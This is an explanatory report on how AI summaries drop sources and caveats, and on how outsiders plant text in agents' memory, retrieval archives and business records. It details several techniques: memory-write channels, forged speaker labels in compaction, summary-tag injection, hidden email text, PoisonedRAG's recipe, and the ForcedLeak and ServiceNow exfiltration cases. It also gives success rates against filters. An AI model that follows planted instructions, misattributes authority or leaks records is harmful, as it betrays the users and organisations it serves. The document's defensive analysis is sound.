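The EBU and BBC study covered sources as well as caveats. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. These answers cited a page that didn't support the claim, gave no source, or credited a source that nobody could check. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and the others in 15–24%.

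In 6% of answers, the assistant seriously blurred opinion and fact. Asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Other answers attributed a claim to a more trusted source than the one it came from. Gemini referred to a consensus on bird flu "from the BBC News and other health authorities", although the BBC only reports what health experts think. The questions may have encouraged this, since each asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible.

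A missing caveat can also make a finding look weaker. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. It evaluated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Better models may explain only part of the change, because the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

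### Medical and social-work records

A news answer usually disappears when the user closes the chat, but a medical note stays on file and guides later treatment. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft a note for them to correct and sign. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that attributed one person's words or history to another. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another picked up a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy orders when a nurse came into the room. The software can make this mistake even when it gets every word right. A medical history has much the same weakness as the delivery-time field, because readers assume that everything in it concerns the patient.

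*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes for family doctors. All six left things out, some overgeneralized, and none was consistently free of errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of them for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. There was no separate category for statements credited to the wrong person, so reviewers would have to count them under another category, and the totals would not show how common they were. Both studies examined scribes at one point in time, so they can't show whether newer ones do better.

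The evidence from social work comes mostly from interviews, which can reveal problems but not how often they occur. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* describes a 2026 study by the institute, a British research body, based on 39 interviews with social workers and managers in 17 local authorities. The charity CARE (2026) says some official records contained false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. According to a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write, but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what human oversight means.

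Summaries may also leave out different details depending on whom they describe. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems, compared with men's, when it summarized case notes. A council that used those summaries to decide who needed care could judge women to need less care than their full notes suggest.

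### People drop caveats too

People made these mistakes long before language models. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in existing intensive-care records. AI may even improve some documents. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, finds that their notes score well for organization and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them.

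When researchers compared people and models on the same material, however, people kept more of the caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries written by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not generalize significantly more than the original articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of those articles as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other specialists, so a press office might do worse. Belem and colleagues found that human-written news stories changed the certainty of 24% of the scientific sentences, while the models changed 44–75%. They caution that the journalists may have had more information and different aims.

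A model's habits can affect every record that a company's agents produce, whereas a careless colleague affects only the notes they write. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant change when they gave several models the same texts again, so the tendency to generalize seems to be stable. CARE reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care and that 98% of British family doctors have access to it through a single platform.

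Readers may also be less inclined to check AI-written text. Just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately, according to BBC research cited in the news study. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a fluent note may discourage a clinician from looking for errors. By contrast, a colleague's hasty note may have abbreviations and gaps that show the reader something is missing.

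Someone who doubts a colleague's note can ask where the information came from. An agent starting a new session has only what it stored, so if the note omits the source, the agent may have nothing else to consult. Software could keep track of sources better than people do, because it can easily attach the original email or recording to every note. But a link helps only if it leads to the original claim. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*.

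## How outsiders get text into an agent's lasting memory

A summary can lose a source by accident, but an outsider can also write a message hoping an agent will save it and read it again in later sessions. The outsider doesn't need access to the agent's memory, because the agent saves the message there.

For the attack to succeed, the agent must save the text, fetch it in a later session and act on it. If the vertical bar means "given that", then

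P(success) = P(saved) × P(fetched | saved) × P(used | fetched)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three steps separately, which shows where an attack fails when it does fail.

### Four channels into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels through which agents write to their memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its wording. The table gives an invented example of each.

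| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | The instruction | An email from Alder tells the agent to remember that Alder's invoices are urgent |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit the developer's rules about what to save | The model's judgment | A brochure calls Alder an approved supplier, and the agent saves this as a useful fact |
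| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarizing prompt and the model | Several attachments mention that Alder's prices are fixed until June, and the agent keeps this in its summary |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A task the agent completed or an error it recovered from | The model's judgment of which steps to keep | The agent follows Alder's ordering guide, which includes copying in an outside address, and saves the steps for next time |

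An explicit command to save text works like any other prompt injection. The model follows the command in a web page or email as if the user had typed it. In one variant, the agent saves the planted text only after the user triggers the command with an everyday reply, such as "yes" to an ordinary question.

Through the standing policy channel, outsiders can get text into an agent's memory without including a command to save it. Developers often use the system prompt, the instructions an agent receives in every session, to tell it to save anything relevant or important. A false statement about company procedure fits that description as well as a true one. An invented account of a past task also fits if it has the same layout as the agent's own records.

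Compaction prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Dash and colleagues say that models treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a claim that appears several times is more likely to reach the summary. An outsider can also supply a document long enough to fill the context window, which triggers compaction while the planted text is still there.

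The fourth channel can do the most damage, because a saved procedure directs what the agent does. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat every error-free run as confirmation that the steps are right, so they may build later versions around the planted step.

Guarding only the command that saves a memory would therefore leave most of these channels open. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that anything an agent observes can be a way into its memory if it can influence what the agent decides to store.

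### How often the attacks work

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, and the material contains planted text. After the session, another model checks the agent's memory for the planted text or a paraphrase of it. A related request in a new session then tests whether the planted text affects the agent's response. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

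| Planted text | Channel | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: affected a later session, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: affected a later session, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save something | Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | Explicit command | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
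| Invented record of a past task | Standing policy | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Extra step in a task | Procedure | No such channel | No such channel | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of cases in which the attack worked from start to finish. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Since both agents ran on the same model, the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. The features that expose Hermes are meant to make it better at long tasks, so a developer who removed them would lose some of that performance.

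In the benchmark's email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the outside material as a labeled block of text and told it to treat the block as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch the material with a tool and might get no such warning.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested released agents on a real mail server with invented inboxes. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and behaved differently in a later session. Attacks succeeded in 49 of 56 cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

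OpenClaw did far worse in this test than in the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write effective emails by practicing on an imitation agent, and they used a different model inside OpenClaw, so the two results don't show how much each change contributed. But they suggest that the 5% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Users may have little chance to notice an agent saving a false memory, because personal agents can check an inbox on a schedule and notify the user only when something seems urgent. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users rarely open the files or databases that hold the agent's memory.

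Whether an agent saves planted text also depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues hid planted text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tested six models that could save memories with a tool. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. Of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 7%. But GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers gave it a set-up modeled on Claude's or Gemini's, which displayed documents and marked what to trust differently.

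Planted memories mostly affected related tasks. When a later request was on the same subject as a planted memory about actions, the system fetched the memory 94–98% of the time, and the agents acted on it in 60–89% of those cases. For unrelated requests, the system fetched it only 13–18% of the time. An outsider who wants to influence payments to Alder therefore has good reason to write about those payments, which also makes the text look relevant to the agent's work.

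Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand in live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that the products were vulnerable but not how often a new attack would work.

### Why filters miss plausible facts

Many companies screen incoming text with software that looks for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on their planted texts. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to check text. It caught 84% of the overt attacks, which contain commands or other recognizable patterns, but only 43% of those that look like ordinary information. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

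A filter can detect suspicious wording in an overt attack, such as an order to remember a preference, but a false fact may be worded normally. In one example from the benchmark, a network guide describes entering a password at an outside website as standard practice. Someone who knows that the company doesn't use that website can tell that the guide is wrong, but the text alone doesn't show it. Alder's email would pass a filter for the same reason.

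Retraining the filters on memory attacks helped little. One filter, PIGuard, caught 47% of the plain-looking attacks after retraining, up from 18%, but its detection rate for overt attacks fell slightly to 48%. PromptArmor did no better after Dash and colleagues adapted it.

A cautious agent might not save even plausible facts. OpenClaw saved only 8% of them, compared with 65% for Hermes. A narrow rule about what an agent may store can therefore stop some text that a filter would let through. Dash and colleagues recommend such rules as the simplest first defense.

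Even a filter that judged every fact correctly could miss a problem that arises only when facts are combined. Suppose an agent saves one note that urgent invoices need only one approval and another that Alder's invoices are urgent. Neither looks alarming, but together they let a payment through with less scrutiny. *MemPoison* (2026) found that some attacks use fragments that are each plausible alone, and concluded that checking each record when the agent saves it isn't enough.

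A filter could use other signals besides wording. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the security firm Forcepoint, proposes a risk score that rises when a new memory introduces an unfamiliar contact, contradicts an older memory or concerns a sensitive subject such as banking. Alder's email would raise the score because it concerns banking, and would raise it further if the agent remembered the old account. However, the score treats a company wiki as a low-risk source. Once an agent had copied "Finance approved new bank details" to the wiki, the sentence would be rated less risky. Faizan illustrates the idea with a short simulation but does not test it on a working agent.

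Instructions to the model are another common defense, but they can also fail when the attacker adapts. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve a warning against saving memories from outside documents. The warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%. When the researchers designed new attacks that took the warning into account, the rate rose to 65%. The same warning kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0% against both kinds of attack.

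### When compaction records an outsider as the user

Compaction can give an outsider's words even more authority by crediting them to the user. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) traced this to how some coding agents prepare a conversation for the summarizer.

An agent program normally stores each message with a type, or role. There are separate types for the user's messages, the model's replies, and tool results, such as the contents of a file or web page. The type is kept in its own field, which the text of a message can't change.

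When some programs compact a conversation, they join all the messages into one long text, with a plain label before each to show who was speaking. If a web page in the conversation contains a line that starts with the user's label, that line looks exactly like a real user message in the joined text. Similarly, if a clerk copied a pile of letters into one transcript with the sender's name before each, a supplier could forge a message from the finance director by including a line that began with the director's name.

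The attack works even if the summarizer makes no mistakes. Part of the summarizer's job is to record what the user asked for and allowed, so an accurate summary of the joined text will include the forged line as one of the user's instructions or permissions. The program then discards the original messages, which were the only evidence of where the line came from.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in the conversations of nine released coding agents and ran each agent's compaction prompt with three models, for 15 trials per agent. Five of the agents flatten messages into one text, as just described, and four keep the message types.

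| Agent | How it passes messages to the summarizer | Trials in which the summary credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| opencode | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| Aider | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| OpenHands | One flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue | Separate messages with types | 0 of 15 for each |

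The last four agents' summaries often included the planted line too, but presented it as text from a document. In a separate test on pi, the summary credited the line to the user 87% of the time with the forged label and 6% of the time when the same words appeared without it.

Dash and colleagues list the failure to tell sources apart as a limitation of language models. Dabirsiaghi argues that in these five agents it is a bug in ordinary code, since no model could recover information that the program had already removed. That argument is convincing for forged labels, but keeping message types would not have preserved the attribution in Alder's note, because Alder's email didn't pretend to come from the user. The mail agent dropped "Alder says" even though it had the information that the message came from outside.

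#### Repeated compaction

In Dabirsiaghi's test, a planted line didn't fade with repeated summarizing, unlike the old instruction that an agent forgets in Du's illustration. Dabirsiaghi compacted each of 18 pi conversations five times. The line was present in 72% of the summaries and credited to the user in 67%, and neither figure changed from the first round to the fifth, even though the model rewrote the text each time and the summaries roughly doubled in length. Later summaries would therefore pose little risk if a defender kept the line out of the first, but they couldn't be relied on to remove a line the defender had missed.

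At every conversation length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens, pi's summary credited the line to the user in all three trials.

#### From a false approval to an action

Dabirsiaghi then tested whether an agent would act on the false approval. The tests used pi's real compaction prompt, but with a simple, purpose-built agent that could run commands in a sealed container. The falsely approved command downloaded and ran a harmless test program from a server standing in for the attacker's.

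The agent ran the command in all five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, and in two of five when it was about 263,000. A genuine user approval produced the same results as the forged one at each length, and without any approval the agent never ran the command. The lower rate in long conversations therefore doesn't show that the agent detected the forgery. Dabirsiaghi found that approvals became less prominent in the summaries of longer conversations, which may explain the lower rate.

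Planting the line four times in a long conversation led to no executions in five trials, even though every summary credited the approval to the user. The summarizer seems to have treated the repeated lines as boilerplate. In the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, repeated claims were among the most likely to be saved. Repetition may therefore help a claim enter memory but make an agent less likely to act on it, though five trials are too few to be sure.

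In one experiment, Dabirsiaghi used the complete pi program, changing a setting so that the short sessions would compact properly. A scripted user asked for help with a failing test, and the agent fetched a setup guide from a web server. In all six sessions with the planted line, the agent read the installation script and declined to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of the six sessions. It did so in none of five matching sessions without the line. A sixth session without the line couldn't be used to test the effect because the agent ran the script before compaction.

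One of the resulting summaries is a clear case of laundered authority. It kept the agent's concerns about the script, including that the download was unencrypted and that the script registered the computer with an outside service. But it added that the user had approved running the script, although there was no new evidence about its safety.

Forging evidence was much harder than forging permission. In another staged test, each conversation included a thorough review in which the agent had refused to run the script. Dabirsiaghi added forged approvals, forged claims that the agent had checked the script, or both, and in some trials also a forged test result. The agent ran the script in only 1 of 40 trials. Some summaries included a note that the claimed checks didn't match the agent's findings. A summarizer can check a claim about evidence against the rest of the conversation, but it usually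 has nothing to check a user's permission against.

These results have limits besides the small sample sizes. All the execution tests used OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 5 refused to summarize an openly malicious conversation in 10 of 18 trials. In live tests with a program that would have stolen passwords, the agent never ran it, even when its memory contained the approval. Many products also block risky commands whether or not the model treats them as approved.

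### Repairing compaction in code

The simplest repair is to alter, or "escape", any text in a tool result that looks like a speaker label before joining the messages. The summarizer can still read the line, but it no longer looks like the start of a user's message. Dabirsiaghi expects this to lower the attack's success rate to that of unlabeled text, which was 6% for pi, but none of the experiments tests the repair directly. The other option is to keep the message types, as four of the agents already do. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the developers of the other five.

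Telling the summarizer to ignore commands in the conversation is less effective. Gemini CLI's prompt includes such a rule, so Dabirsiaghi tried it on flattened text, though Gemini CLI itself doesn't flatten conversations. The rule cut the share of summaries that credited the planted line to the user from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model, and from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic one. A model can obey the rule and still record the line as the user's, because it can record a request without carrying it out.

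A program can also check the summary afterwards, since it still has the user's real messages. Dabirsiaghi's check compares each statement that the summary credits to the user with those messages and with the outside text. If a statement is more similar to the outside text than to any of those messages, the program keeps it but marks it as unattributed.

At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the laundered statements and wrongly demoted 2% of 324 legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%, and the loosest caught 56% and demoted none. Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly all the laundered statements but demoted at least 72% of the legitimate ones, because good summaries paraphrase what the user said.

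The check would probably do no better than 77% against an attacker, because Dabirsiaghi wrote the planted texts before designing it, and someone who knew about it could imitate the user's wording. The legitimate statements also came from only four conversations. Still, the principle could work outside coding agents. For Alder's note, the program would compare "Finance approved new bank details" with what finance had written and find no match.

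### Summaries of chats and emails

A commercial service has shown much the same weakness as the flattening agents. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. When a session ends, Amazon's service has a model summarize the conversation. It can keep the summary for up to a year and adds it to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

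The service marks the start and end of the conversation with tags in the same text that the summarizing model reads. Unit 42 set up a web page that contained copies of those tags. When the assistant fetched the page, the tags made part of it look like instructions for writing the summary instead of part of the conversation. The model followed that part and added the attacker's goal to the summary under its own heading. In a later session, the goal had the authority of system instructions, and the assistant booked a trip as the user asked but also sent the booking details to an outside server.

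Unit 42 used the real Amazon service and its default summarizing prompt, but the assistant it tested was a demonstration with the optional protections switched off. Amazon replied that its prompt-attack filter, Bedrock Guardrails, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that this filter, together with a step that screens user input, can stop this attack, but it doesn't report how well they work against other versions of the attack.

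An outsider can also falsify a summary without touching the agent's memory. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test at Forcepoint with two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One contained a different invoice amount and date in white letters of zero size. A reader couldn't see this text, but it made up almost half of the 1,009 characters that the program sent to the model.

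The model summarized each email ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and an amount more than five times the real one, and none mentioned the conflicting details in the visible text. All ten summaries of the original gave the right contact and deadline.

This was a laboratory test of a summarizer that Gibney built without safeguards, using one message and one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The temperature was zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. The summaries weren't saved anywhere, but if an employee filed one in a CRM, the false amount would become a company record. Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that a reader can see, which would stop this attack but wouldn't protect against false statements in the visible text.

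IT Brew (2025) reports a similar attack that worked on a real product, Google's Gemini. In a demonstration by the security group 0din, hidden text made Gemini add a false warning to an email summary, with a phone number for fake technical support.

### Planting text through the user's own message

Keeping message types protects a user only if outside text is labeled as outside text when it arrives. Some websites get around this protection with buttons that offer to summarize a page with AI. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains two requests, one to summarize the page and one to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives both as the user's own words, although the user may have read neither.

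In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and some of the messages asked the assistant to remember entire passages of advertising. Free software for making the buttons is available online, marketed by its makers as a way to be cited more often in AI answers.

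Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the messages' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot. But its walkthrough, which uses a fictional website, shows the site listed as a trusted source in an assistant's saved memories after one click.

Such a memory could also benefit people who had nothing to do with the button. Microsoft points out that many of the websites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that treats a website as reliable may treat strangers' posts there as reliable too, even though the company that runs the site never vouched for them.

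Someone can also plant a memory by using the agent directly. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, a 2025 attack that works through ordinary questions to the agent. It planted its text more than 95% of the time on three older models, though later researchers noted that the conditions were idealized. If customers and employees share an agent with a single memory, labeling a message as coming from the user doesn't show which user wrote it.

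## How planted text spreads through shared records

Planted text can mislead more readers in a wiki, ticket system or document archive than in one agent's memory, because everyone who searches those records may find it. A reader may trust the text simply because it is in the company's own system, even though this shows only that some person or program was able to put it there.

How much the location reveals about the author depends on who can add to the store. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

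P(in the store | an insider wrote it) ÷ P(in the store | an outsider wrote it)

Finding a statement in a ledger that only finance staff can edit is strong evidence that an insider wrote it, because outsiders' statements almost never get in. Finding one in a CRM that saves everything the public types into a web form is no evidence of that. A wiki that agents update from incoming email falls somewhere in between.

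### Planting an answer in a large archive

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) tested how much planted text it takes to control a RAG system's answer to a chosen question. The attacker can add a few texts to the archive but can't read it or query the language model.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, it must be among the few texts that the system fetches for the question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues met each condition with a separate part of the text:

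P = Q ⊕ I

Here P is the planted text, ⊕ means joining two pieces end to end, Q is the target question copied word for word, and I is a passage of about 30 words that states the false answer. Copying the question works because it makes the planted text closely resemble the question. GPT-4 wrote the passage, and the researchers checked that a model reading only that passage gave the false answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again, and it usually needed no more than three attempts. For a question about who runs OpenAI, the passage contained no command and reported that Tim Cook had left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

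The table shows the results for Google's PaLM 2 with five planted texts for each of 100 questions per archive.

| Archive | Texts in the archive | Correct answers without the attack | Attacker's chosen answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

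The attack, which plants a copied question together with a false passage, succeeded 88–99% of the time across the eight models tested. On Natural Questions, planting only the question got the text fetched every time but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Planting only the false passage succeeded 69% of the time, because the system fetched it less often. An explicit command to give the false answer succeeded 62% of the time, so a plain false statement can be more effective than an instruction. On HotpotQA, the false passage succeeded every time even without the copied question.

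The size of the archive gave little protection because the system fetched only five texts per question. The attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of what the model read was planted. Planted text therefore crowded out nearly everything else, which is an easier case for the attacker than a single false document among genuine ones. The models tested are also several generations old. *Confundo* (2026) adds that real systems index chunks rather than whole documents, so the words that get a text retrieved could be separated from the false claim.

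Newer attacks need only one document, which presents a false claim as news. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a method that writes the claim as an update to existing knowledge and revises it until a stand-in model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Models tend to favor their training, or honest documents retrieved at the same time, over a passage that contradicts them. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) addresses this by having the planted document explain the contradiction, for instance by reporting a dated discovery in an archive or a committee's decision to credit someone else. The model can then treat the honest documents as out of date.

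Genuine updates take the same form. Alder's email reports a change of bank, so an older wiki page with the previous account number wouldn't be evidence against it. The search ignores who wrote the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls for research on retrieval systems that preserve provenance during this step.

### Claims that an agent can't check

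A false answer does more damage when an agent acts on it. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for security flaws in software and learn from write-ups, which are public posts explaining how someone solved a similar problem. They wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. In some tests they gave the agent the false write-up, and in others the agent had to find it in a collection of 8,651. They counted the attack as a success if the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in the planted text.

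The tests covered 11 security puzzles and 11 known flaws in real software. The difficulty of the problem mattered less than whether the agent had evidence against the false claim. Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels:

| Level | Where the agent could find evidence against a false claim | How often agents adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | In the code and other files it has been given | Almost never |
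| Knowledge-verifiable | In what the model learned during training | Depended on the model |
| Runtime-dependent | Only in how outside software behaves when it runs | Almost always |

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected every planted claim about three well-documented flaws, but adopted the planted claims about seven of eight flaws that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, which concerned the database program Redis and which an earlier model had adopted, because it had enough background knowledge of Redis. Other companies' models were just as vulnerable when there was no competing write-up. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine puzzles on which Park and colleagues compared them.

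The levels fit the results closely partly because Park and colleagues looked at the results when they assigned levels to the real flaws. A claim's level can also depend on what the agent examines. In one puzzle, agents believed a false claim about the database program SQLite when the researchers gave them the write-up, but an agent working through the whole task found code that contradicted it. Park and colleagues also removed correct write-ups from the collection where necessary, so that the false one had no competition. With moderate competition, agents adopted false claims less often but still adopted some.

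The experiment showed that agents tended to accept a plausible claim when nothing at hand contradicted it. None of them looked for more evidence, for example by checking which version of a program was installed or testing how it behaved. The most effective write-ups had features that would also persuade a person, including a first-person account, invented measurements, and an explanation of why the correct solution supposedly fails.

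In five puzzles where the agent could fall back on the source code, adoption fell from 100% to about zero when the agent was instructed to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't. Asking for several sources also helped, but only if one of them was correct. Both measures depend on correct evidence being available.

Many facts about a company are probably as hard for an agent to check as the runtime-dependent claims, although Park and colleagues didn't test business records. For example, an agent couldn't confirm from its training or from an invoice whether finance had approved Alder's new account.

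### Pages that anyone can edit

Deep-research agents answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the same pages kept turning up, which could let an outsider target the agents without predicting their searches. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public supplies the content. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

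The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to the short preview of one page, without posting anything online. The added words promoted a product or business that didn't exist.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the planted words | Reports that named the invented product, out of all runs | Reports that named it, out of runs that received the words |
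|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The two conditions from *PoisonedRAG* apply here too, so Co-STORM's overall rate is 0.61 × 0.51, or about 0.31. This attack didn't crowd out honest sources. In a version with full Reddit threads, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the reports still named the invented product in 30–53% of the runs that received it.

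When the agents received the planted text, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All of them used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, so agents using current models may make such recommendations less often. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false material online, so they examined the agents' citations instead. About 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-generated pages, compared with about 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's equivalent.

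A report by Co-STORM shows how an agent can launder a claim while citing its source. A sentence planted in a Reddit comment told readers to choose Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, for the best Mexican food near Austin. The report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and linked to the Reddit page. Readers could follow the link to find the comment, but the report had made one anonymous remark sound like a general opinion.

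After the researchers released an early draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum's pages. The researchers then planted an invented compound in the search results and ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The compound appeared in 46 of the reports, or 10%.

Common filters would have trouble catching the planted text. A filter that looks for unnatural wording would tend to remove ordinary posts instead, because the snippets with planted text were more fluent. The finished reports looked normal too. Each was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. This comparison favors the attacker, since two answers to the same question should be alike, but the result is consistent with the fact that only a small part of each report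 had changed.

Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience.

### Outsiders' text in business records

A web form can put a stranger's words into a company's CRM. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, for example, saves what a visitor enters as a sales lead. The Hacker News (2025) describes an attack called ForcedLeak, in which researchers at the security firm Noma typed instructions for an AI agent into the form's description field. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, to process new leads. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the researchers' instructions. It collected details of other leads from the CRM and sent them to an outside web address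 as part of a request for an image. Salesforce's security rules still allowed requests to that address, although its registration had expired and anyone could buy it for about $5.

Salesforce took back the address and said, in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, that it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches block the route the data took out, but they don't change who can write to the CRM or what the agent reads there. The Hacker News reports advice to search existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions.

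The visitor who filled in the form had no permission to read any leads, but the agent was working for the employee, who did. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with more permissions than they have into acting for them.

In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni demonstrated the same problem with support tickets in Now Assist, a set of agents from the software company ServiceNow. He created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. In a new ticket, this user instructed any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to ask other agents for help if necessary. When an administrator's request led an agent to read the ticket, it called on a more powerful agent that could read and change records. The restricted text then appeared in the first user's ticket, even though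 ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Unless a company changes the settings, these agents act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who filled in the field. Let W be the set of actions that the writer may take, and R the set that the person invoking the agent may take. The planted text can then give the writer indirect access to

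R \ W

which means everything in R that is not in W, as far as the agents' tools allow. In the demonstration, this included reading the restricted ticket. In other tests, Costello had agents make a user an administrator and send the contents of records out by email.

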